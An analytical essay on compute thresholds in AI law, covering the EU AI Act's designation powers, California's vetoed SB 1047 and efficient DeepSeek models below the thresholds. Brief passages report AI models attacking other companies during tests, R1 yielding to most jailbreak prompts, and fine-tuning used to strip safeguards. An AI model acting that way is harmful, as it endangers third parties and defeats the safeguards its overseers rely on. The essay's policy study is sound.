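According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, only one of the annex's criteria concerns compute. The Commission weighs the criteria together, and no single one is required. They include users and market reach because the Act's concept of systemic risk covers the damage an ordinary fault can do when millions of people depend on the same model. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission wrote that a model less advanced than the state of the art may pose systemic risk through its reach, scalability or scaffolding (the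 surrounding software that lets it plan and use tools). It has since added that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents.

The Act is more lenient with designated providers than with those above the threshold. A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, whereas a provider above 10^25 has them from the moment its model qualifies. After six months, a designated provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and objective reasons, and it can ask again six months after a refusal. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified the Commission but didn't. In that case, the duties date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined.

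*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the most detailed argument for using this power on a specific model. ESM3, the protein-sequence model discussed earlier with Biden's biology threshold, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the European threshold. Annex XIII names biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output. The paper infers from this that the legislators had biological risks in mind and left the Commission free to designate such a model regardless of its training compute.

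The inference about Annex XIII seems right, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Its own indicator for those requires a model to produce language, images or video, so a model that produces protein sequences does not meet it. ESM3 would have to qualify under the exception for models that are unusually general despite missing the indicator, and a provider could argue that designing proteins is one task, much as transcribing speech is. The Commission may therefore be unable to designate a highly specialised tool for designing pathogens, however dangerous it is. The American order's biology threshold avoided this problem because it applied to "any model".

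It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold or accepted any provider's rebuttal, although it has had the power to do both since August 2025. The Act requires it to publish and maintain a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. But the list would not include a model whose provider had successfully rebutted the presumption, and Article 52 does not require the Commission to state whether a model was listed because of its compute or because the Commission designated it.

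### The first months of enforcement

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, and require corrective measures, up to withdrawal from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

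The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

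cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information that autumn, after both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. These requests show that the Office can act within weeks of getting its powers. They provide little evidence about designation, because the two companies make the best-known models in the world and could be identified without a qualified alert.

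The threshold was still 10^25 in the Act's consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which includes that summer's amendments. Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts (rules it can make without a new law) to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

A review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note from February that was seen by the news service MLex and summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether that meant no action in 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming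 test* that experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, that tens of models were expected to pass it within months, and that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, did much of the technical groundwork. It set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on which models are general-purpose and which pose systemic risk, and the Commission drew on their advice for the 2025 guidelines. Erben and colleagues' study for the Centre covers how to measure compute under the Act most fully. They also say that compute has become a weaker guide to capability. If they are right, a compute threshold of any size will sort models less well than it did in 2023.

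It isn't obvious whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. As more models pass 10^25 operations, raising it would let the AI Office concentrate on the frontier. But better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. The Act's own standard supports raising it, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophes should be more hesitant, at least until designation has been shown to work, because models between 10^25 and the new threshold would be covered only if the Commission designated them.

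### What the Commission can find out

In principle, designation deals with capable models trained below the compute threshold better than any other provision in these laws. California's legislators conceded that a dangerous model behind the frontier might require another law. The Commission can bring such a model under the rules by issuing a decision, which it can base on the model's capabilities.

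The Commission must know what a model does before designating it, but designation is for models that nobody had to report to it. It has had trouble examining even well-known models closely. In May 2026, before its enforcement powers began, it was relying on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered to let it examine GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview had produced no access. Britain's AI Security Institute, which works outside the Act, had already tested Mythos.

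Defenders of the European design can reply that this is no longer the situation, because information requests and panel alerts now fill the gap. That reply holds for large companies. The AI Office no longer has to wait for an offer, and it can evaluate a model itself if the provider's answers are insufficient.

The AI Office is in a weaker position with models below 10^25. Mondaq describes information requests as a way to check compliance with the Act's duties, and providers below the threshold have few. They must document how they tested a model and what the results were, so the AI Office can ask for that. But they have no duty to test for dangerous capabilities, because that duty comes with the systemic-risk category. If a provider never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon, its documentation will contain nothing on the subject. Providers of free open-source models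 below the threshold don't even have to keep this documentation, but that is less worrying because anyone, including the panel, can download and test those models. The AI Office is more likely to miss dangerous capabilities in a closed model from a company that few people are watching.

The scientific panel could help there, because its members follow research that officials may miss, but it is new. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported around the start of enforcement that the panel had 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting. Its second regular meeting, the first in person, took place on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. For closed models, the panel's members will depend on published results or on someone inside the company.

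The AI Office has opened several channels for reporting violations of the AI Act. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers and contractors. This inbox is probably the most promising source of information on an obscure model. The other channels are poorly suited to that purpose. The general complaints tool excludes the obligations of general-purpose models. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about its provider, but they must allege a breach of the Act, and a provider below the threshold does not breach the Act by failing to examine a dangerous capability.

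Following up on all of these sources also takes staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

Even a well-informed and well-staffed Commission would usually designate models late. The compute presumption can apply before training begins, but a designation based on capability requires someone to have tested the model, and the provider's duties start only when it receives the decision. The provider of a closed model can then add safeguards or withdraw it. If the weights are already public, the Commission can order the provider to stop distributing them, but downloaded copies will still work.

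## 2024: California's cost test, its veto and the early critique

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. In Europe, by contrast, officials can extend coverage to a model that falls below the compute threshold. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the California bill, and both houses passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. California enacted a pared-down successor, SB 53, a year later.

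The bill required more than disclosure. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training, publish a redacted copy, file a yearly compliance statement with the attorney general and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026 it would also have needed a yearly outside audit. It would have had to be able to shut the model down, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the model's compute cost, and 30 percent for later violations. Because of these duties, mistakenly covering a harmless model would have cost its developer more than under a law that only requires reports.

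### What counted as a covered model

A developer would have calculated the cost of a training run by multiplying the computing power used by the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company with its own data centers therefore couldn't have avoided coverage by reporting low internal costs. Developers would also have known the price before training began. However, they would have made the estimate themselves, and the bill required only that it be reasonable.

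Under a separate test, a fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The compute threshold was 30 percent of 10^26 operations, close to the one-third share that the European Commission uses for modified models. But California's threshold did not rise with the compute used to train the original model, so for an original trained with 10^27 operations it would have been only 3 percent.

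The $10 million condition was a late addition; a California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version shows a fine-tuning test based on compute alone. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says that the sponsors added the cost condition to protect open-source developers, and that no agency could change it. It also says that only a developer's own fine-tuning would count toward the threshold, because a developer may not know how much fine-tuning an open model has already had.

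The provision for cheaper fine-tuning was awkwardly drafted. The bill made developers responsible for "derivatives" of their models that they controlled, and defined one kind of derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor this kind of derivative. The drafters probably meant the dollar figure to describe the upper limit on operations, but a court would have had to settle the question.

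### Cheaper chips and the $100 million condition

At first, the dollar figure seemed to restate the compute threshold. Senator Scott Wiener's office had said that a model meeting the original threshold of 10^26 would cost over $100 million to train. Transformer's *Wiener* reports that the senator then announced the cost condition at a public event, to stress that the bill targeted the "absolute largest models", not start-ups.

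As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more developers each year, because more of them can afford to cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have exceeded 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and that the number of new ones will rise each year. A fixed dollar threshold has the opposite effect, because a run of the same size costs less each year and eventually falls below the threshold.

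A run of 10^26 operations contains 10^8 blocks of 10^18 operations. It therefore costs exactly $100 million when a block costs $1. If p is the price of a block in dollars, a model was covered only if its training took more than

the larger of 10^26 and (10^8 ÷ p) × 10^18 operations.

| Price per 10^18 operations | Cost of a 10^26 run | Operations a covered model must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $200 million | 10^26 |
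| $1.00 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 |
| $0.25 | $25 million | 4 × 10^26 |
| $0.10 | $10 million | 10^27 |

At prices above $1 per block, only the compute threshold determines whether a model is covered. Below $1, only the cost condition does, and each halving of the price doubles the number of operations needed for coverage. Prices in 2024 were near this turning point. The earlier estimate of $125 million for a 10^26 run on rented H100s comes to $1.25 per block. *SB 1047 is weakened*, a blog post written when the cost condition appeared, cites a rough estimate of $70 million by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. That implies a price of 70 cents, at which a model would have needed more than 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered. For fine-tuning, the turning point was 33 cents, so compute would have remained the deciding test for longer.

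*SB 1047 is weakened* objected to joining the two conditions with "and" because the bill would now become weaker over time instead of stricter. The post conceded that the largest developers would soon be spending far more than $100 million anyway. The trends cited earlier support both points. If the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the effective compute threshold rises by about 39 percent a year, while the compute used for notable models was growing fourfold a year. A developer that kept pace with the frontier would have stayed covered. But the bill could have covered a company that trained a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations at $1 per block and not a second company that repeated the run a year later. The second company would have paid only about $72 million, even though better algorithms would probably have made its model more capable.

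One reader of the post replied that this might not matter much. The reader argued that if money buys capability fairly efficiently, the first hazardous model will probably be very expensive, and the government will have had time to respond by the time another can be built for $100 million. The reader still worried about cases where hazardous models arrive very soon or algorithms suddenly improve. The argument is reasonable for the first hazardous model but weaker for later ones, because someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need the first one.

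The bill required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds by regulation by January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into covered models known to be reasonably likely to cause critical harm. But it could not change the dollar amounts, which were to rise with inflation. If it had learned that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous and lowered the compute threshold to match, those models would still have been outside the law, because at $1 per block they would have cost only $10 million each. The bill also gave officials no power to designate an individual model. The agency could therefore narrow the law's coverage but, once computing cost less than $1 per block, could not widen it.

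### The governor's objection

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

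Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Those complaints are compatible, because a measure that tracks risk badly will cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. SIIA's *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), an industry coalition letter, had made the same argument in May, calling the bill's definition both too broad and too narrow.

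Supporters had a better reply about the remedy. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if small models are also dangerous, the natural response is to cover them too. He quoted Michael Cohen, who said Newsom could have asked for a broader bill, or begun with large models and expanded the law later. The journalist Kelsey Piper added that there are good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping barriers to entry low for start-ups. All three doubted, perhaps rightly, that Newsom had given his real reasons, but his motives don't affect whether the argument is sound.

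Newsom was right that size and cost thresholds can miss dangerous models. The MegaSyn experiment had already shown that a specialised drug-design tool can be dangerous. But in his veto message he gave no example and proposed no way to find such models. Biden's order, still in force at the time, had partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold for biology. Any partial law can create a false sense of security, but that risk has to be weighed against what the law would reveal. The veto left California without required reports on either large or small models.

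His suggestion about high-risk settings suits other harms better than catastrophes. A hospital's diagnostic software deserves scrutiny because of where it is used, but someone with an ordinary account could get help making a pathogen from a general-purpose chatbot, a setting nobody would have classified as high-risk beforehand. Mowshowitz made the same point about open-weight models, whose developers cannot control how people use them after release.

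The objection is strongest against the bill's heavier provisions. An earlier version exempted developers from most duties if they gave reasonable assurance that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, but the enrolled text had no such exemption. A developer with a harmless model above both thresholds would have faced audits and shutdown requirements with no way to rebut the model's classification. Newsom was evidently willing to accept size as a trigger for a lighter law. In 2025, after a working group he had convened issued its report, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the new law dropped the shutdown requirement, the mandatory audits and the penalties tied to compute cost.

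### Hooker's critique

Hooker (2024) made the fullest technical case against compute thresholds that year, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. At the time, she led Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models. She concludes that the thresholds governments had written are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

She begins with small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older Falcon 180B. Cohere's own Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM with only 4.5 percent as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, the best scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. More and more large models also scored below the best small one.

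These results show that size is a poor guide to performance when models come from different years or developers. They are weaker evidence about the legal thresholds, which count operations rather than parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute to train as a 180-billion-parameter one if it is trained on 22.5 times as many tokens, so the difference in size may greatly overstate the difference in operations. Hooker also writes that small models are becoming "riskier", but a leaderboard of general ability does not measure whether a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack. No deployed model had met the American threshold when she wrote, so she could not show a small model matching a model above it.

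She then explains why the relationship keeps changing. Removing duplicates and poor material from the training data lets a developer reach the same performance with less computation. Training on instructions and human preferences adds a lot of ability with little computation. A model can also search outside documents or read whole books while answering, so a user could supply sensitive biological data that was not in its training data. A new architecture could change the relationship again, as earlier ones did for vision and language. A compute threshold also does not account for safety training, so two models trained with equal compute fall on the same side of it even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

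Later work supports this part of the critique. Ansari (2026) treats falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computation during use could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. A threshold that included this computation would depend on how people use the model, which is much harder to regulate. However, the paper notes that a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in this computation.

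Hooker's third argument is that nobody can forecast which abilities appear at which scale. Besides the gap between loss and ability discussed earlier, she points out that researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires a training run. Lawmakers need forecasts several orders of magnitude ahead in compute, and small errors grow over that range. Code generation is an exception, since it improves fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. This matters for cyber risk, but writing working code is a different task from breaking into a defended network. Hooker is right that no government had justified 10^25 or 10^26 scientifically.

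Her conclusion that thresholds will probably fail would follow if a threshold were meant to mark the point where models become dangerous, but defenders claim less for it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes thresholds as a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to select models for evaluation. Transformer grants that small models sometimes beat large ones but replies that frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. Heim and Koessler think it is misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because the two work together.

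On this view, a filter only has to be better than the available alternatives. That answers the criticism that compute is imprecise, but it is a weaker defense of a fixed threshold. If the models trained with the most compute are the most capable at any given time, a regulator should focus on whichever models currently rank highest, and a threshold chosen in 2023 will gradually stop separating them from the rest. Even if compute is the best single filter, it isn't necessarily enough on its own, and a regulator can combine it with designation or a separate test for biological models.

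Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts itself. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, which could include compute and tests for specific dangers, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. They could rank specialised models separately, comparing protein models, for example, only with each other. This would address Newsom's concern more directly than his veto did.

The proposal has practical problems of its own. If developers released 200 models in a year, a 5 percent rule would select 10. If hobbyists released another 800 small ones, it would select 50, although the original models were no more dangerous than before. A developer also couldn't know before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on test results and what its competitors released that year.

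## 2025: efficient, distilled and reasoning models below the line

Much of Hooker's evidence came from small models that beat older, larger ones, but a stronger case appeared within months. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, and in January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, which builds on the same base model and reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek published enough about both for outsiders to count the operations used to train them, information that its main American competitors keep secret. The arithmetic would be the same for a company in San Francisco, so whether American or European law can reach a company in China is a separate question.

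The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and a data set of 14.8 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Extending the model to longer texts and fine-tuning it added less than 5 percent to the chip time, which brings the total to about 3.4 × 10^24 operations.

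Estimating compute from hardware use gives a similar result. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At 40 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak speed, that comes to 4 × 10^24 operations. However, DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is about twice as high. A regulator who used the 8-bit peak and assumed 60 percent utilisation, the top of Erben and colleagues' range, would get 1.2 × 10^25 and conclude that the European presumption applied. The parameter formula makes that total very unlikely, so it is a useful cross-check.

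In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the later model, V3 did slightly better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (88.5 percent against 87.2), and clearly better on the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond (59.1 against 49.9). It did worse on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts (24.9 against 38.2). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* uses an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4o, nearly 12 times V3's total. The estimate does not come from OpenAI, but it would have to be nearly 12 times too high for the two totals to be equal.

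Only some of DeepSeek's efficiency gains affect a compute trigger. Using 8-bit numbers and keeping the chips busy while data moved between them reduced the chip time per operation, but not the number of operations. The mixture-of-experts design reduced the number by using only some of the model's parameters for each token. A conventional model with all 671 billion parameters active would have taken about 6 × 10^25 operations to train on the same data, six times the European threshold. It would probably have been a better model, but DeepSeek matched GPT-4o without it.

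DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 would have fallen short of both thresholds in California's vetoed SB 1047, by a factor of 30 on compute and 18 on cost.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

DeepSeek-V3 is one example of the general fall in the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that once needed C₀ operations needs, after t years,

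C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

Biden signed his order in October 2023, about 3.1 years before December 2026. The result for the order's 10^26 threshold depends heavily on g, and researchers disagree about its value. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate of about threefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds a smaller gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, compared with the 22,000-fold implied by the 2024 estimate. Those totals are equivalent to steady gains of 2.25-fold and 2.7-fold a year.

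*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate than earlier work, though it is broadly consistent with it. The study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale, which allowed comparisons between models that had never taken the same test. Its method does not assume any relationship between compute and ability, so it is a useful check on studies that do. The table adds a sixfold rate as a fast case.

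| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 | When it fell below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | 8 × 10^24 | about September 2026 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | about December 2025 |
| 6-fold | 4 × 10^23 | about February 2025 |

At all three rates, a developer could by now build the kind of model the order's drafters were worried about without reaching even the European threshold. At the threefold rate, this would take a training run about the size of DeepSeek-V3's. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing would cost about $2.3 million at the threefold rate and less than $300,000 at the sixfold rate, compared with $70 million for the original 10^26 operations.

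These figures are less certain than they look in the table. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the decade's gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer that today's language models use. Hoffmann and colleagues' better division of compute between parameters and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and innovations that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. Both of the big changes came before October 2023, so a ten-year average may overstate the progress in pre-training since then. But the study covers only pre-training, and DeepSeek and others have since made large gains in later stages.

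The size of the gain also depends on the size of the run. For a run of 10^16 operations, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that ten years of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency by as little as a factor of 20. If large runs benefit most, a small laboratory can't assume that its efficiency improves as fast as a leading company's, and the coverage gap grows more slowly than the formula implies. The gap could grow faster if AI systems take over part of the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises this possibility because better algorithms come largely from ordinary research and engineering.

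### Reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much a developer can gain after pre-training. DeepSeek started with V3's base model and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and science whose answers a program could check. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer earned a reward that depended mainly on whether it was correct. The training procedure then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

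advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the correct answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how much the model can change at once. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

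DeepSeek did not show R1-Zero how to reason, but during training its answers grew longer and it began to check its work and go back over mistakes. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in several further stages. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, compared with 39.2 for V3 and 79.2 for OpenAI's o1. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 71.5 percent, compared with 59.1 for V3.

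All this took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5 percent of what V3 had taken. If an hour of reinforcement learning involves as many operations as an hour of pre-training, R1's cumulative total is about 3.6 × 10^24. Counting compute cumulatively, as California does, would therefore have made almost no difference. Heim and Koessler were right that training after pre-training used little compute, but it produced a large share of R1's ability at mathematics.

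Another finding in the same paper offers some support for compute thresholds. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Substantial gains appeared only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. This suggests that reinforcement learning amplifies ability the base model already has, so large training runs keep an advantage. However, DeepSeek later applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which then scored 22 percent on AIME, compared with about 8 percent for the standard version.

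DeepSeek's safety tests are more relevant to a disclosure law than its mathematics scores, which don't measure danger. Without the external filter DeepSeek uses in its own service, R1 gave unsafe responses to 86 percent of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 36 percent for V3. The company also warns that better reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable. The tests suggest that the extra training made the model more capable but less safe when someone attacked its safeguards, while adding very little to the training compute that the law counts. They don't establish that R1 could help cause a catastrophe.

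### Thinking longer at the time of use

A reasoning model gets part of its ability from the compute it uses for each answer. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average and solved 61.8 percent, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens on average and solved 24.7 percent. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

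At about 2N operations per token, R1's average solution takes about 6.5 × 10^14 operations. It would take about five billion such solutions to match the compute used to train V3. An individual user can thus get more out of a model through extra reasoning with very little compute.

Extra compute helps some models more than others. Asking GPT-4o each AIME question 64 times and taking the most common answer raised its score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. DeepSeek explains that separate attempts don't build on each other, so a model that cannot correct itself mostly repeats its mistakes. The same technique raised R1's score from 79.8 to 86.7 percent. The models that matter most to regulators are those trained to make good use of long reasoning.

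*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* uses that distinction to propose keeping the 10^26 threshold for all models and adding a lower one, such as 10^24 operations of pre-training, for models whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of compute during use. The lower threshold would cover R1, which used 3.3 × 10^24 operations of pre-training. A developer would know before release whether it had given a model this kind of training, so the rule would not depend on what users do later. However, the rule would cover many more models. At the end of 2023, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* recorded 19 models above 10^24 and only 4 above 10^25. Since then, most leading developers have begun training their models to reason, so the lower threshold may soon apply to nearly every serious language model.

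*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes combining the two quantities in one score, a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute gets the same score if it uses a hundred times as much at inference. The formula would at least treat training and inference compute as substitutes, which current laws do not. A legislature would still have to choose the weights with little evidence and decide which inference compute to count. Compute per answer is a better guide to what the model can do, because the total across all users mostly reflects how popular the model is.

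*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the European presumption, Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none attaches any duty to inference. The paper describes three ways capability now comes from how people deploy a model: longer reasoning and repeated sampling, software that gives the model tools and memory, and compression that lets capable models run on consumer hardware.

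It also lists four ways around a training threshold, taken from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or use unusually large amounts of inference. The European count partly addresses the first three, because a provider must include the training of any existing weights it builds on, but it does not address inference. Ansari writes that a capability needing 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 with enough inference. That hundredfold reduction is illustrative, not measured, and the plateau in GPT-4o's results shows that the amount of training that inference can replace depends heavily on the model.

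The paper then rates twenty measures that governments or companies could apply to inference, such as monitoring how people use a model. Companies already sell or run the technology behind fifteen of them. But the ratings are for a cooperative commercial provider, and none of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Anyone who has an open model's weights can also remove its built-in controls by fine-tuning it. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for initial screening but cannot govern what happens afterward.

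OpenAI's models soon showed that more training compute no longer guarantees a better model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute used to train notable models, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The best models gain about that much in a year. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scores slightly above GPT-4.5.

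This weakens the reply that defenders of thresholds gave to Hooker, that the strongest language models have always been those trained with the most compute. Training compute still roughly separates stronger models from weaker ones, and GPT-5 took a lot of it. But of two flagship models that one company released in the same year, the stronger probably used less training compute. A threshold between them would have covered only the weaker model.

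### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Reinforcement learning worked poorly on DeepSeek's smaller models, but distillation offered an alternative. A strong model (the teacher) answers many questions, and a developer trains a weaker model (the student) to predict the teacher's answers token by token. The student learns from complete worked solutions instead of having to discover a method by trial and error. In a more demanding version, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which requires access to the teacher's internal outputs. The simple version needs only text, which anyone with an account can collect.

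DeepSeek used the simple version, fine-tuning open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 samples it had collected. About 600,000 of these were worked reasoning problems, for which it had kept only correct solutions. The scores below, in percent, are from early 2025, and newer models have long since passed them.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
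|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at competition mathematics but did much worse on science and programming. Distillation seems to transfer a way of working through problems more easily than broad knowledge, which larger models have more room to store. This is somewhat reassuring about weapons, where knowledge matters a great deal. The 32-billion-parameter student is less reassuring because it came fairly close to its teacher on all three tests. It also did much better than a model of the same size trained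 with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of distillation.

The samples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. Going through them three times with a 32-billion-parameter model takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × 3 × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 operations

This is a four-thousandth of the European threshold and would cost a few thousand dollars at the prices used earlier. The Qwen model's original training also counts towards the student's total under both European and Californian rules. But a model of that size would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25, well above the 36 trillion in the Commission's examples, so adding the original run probably wouldn't bring the student above either threshold.

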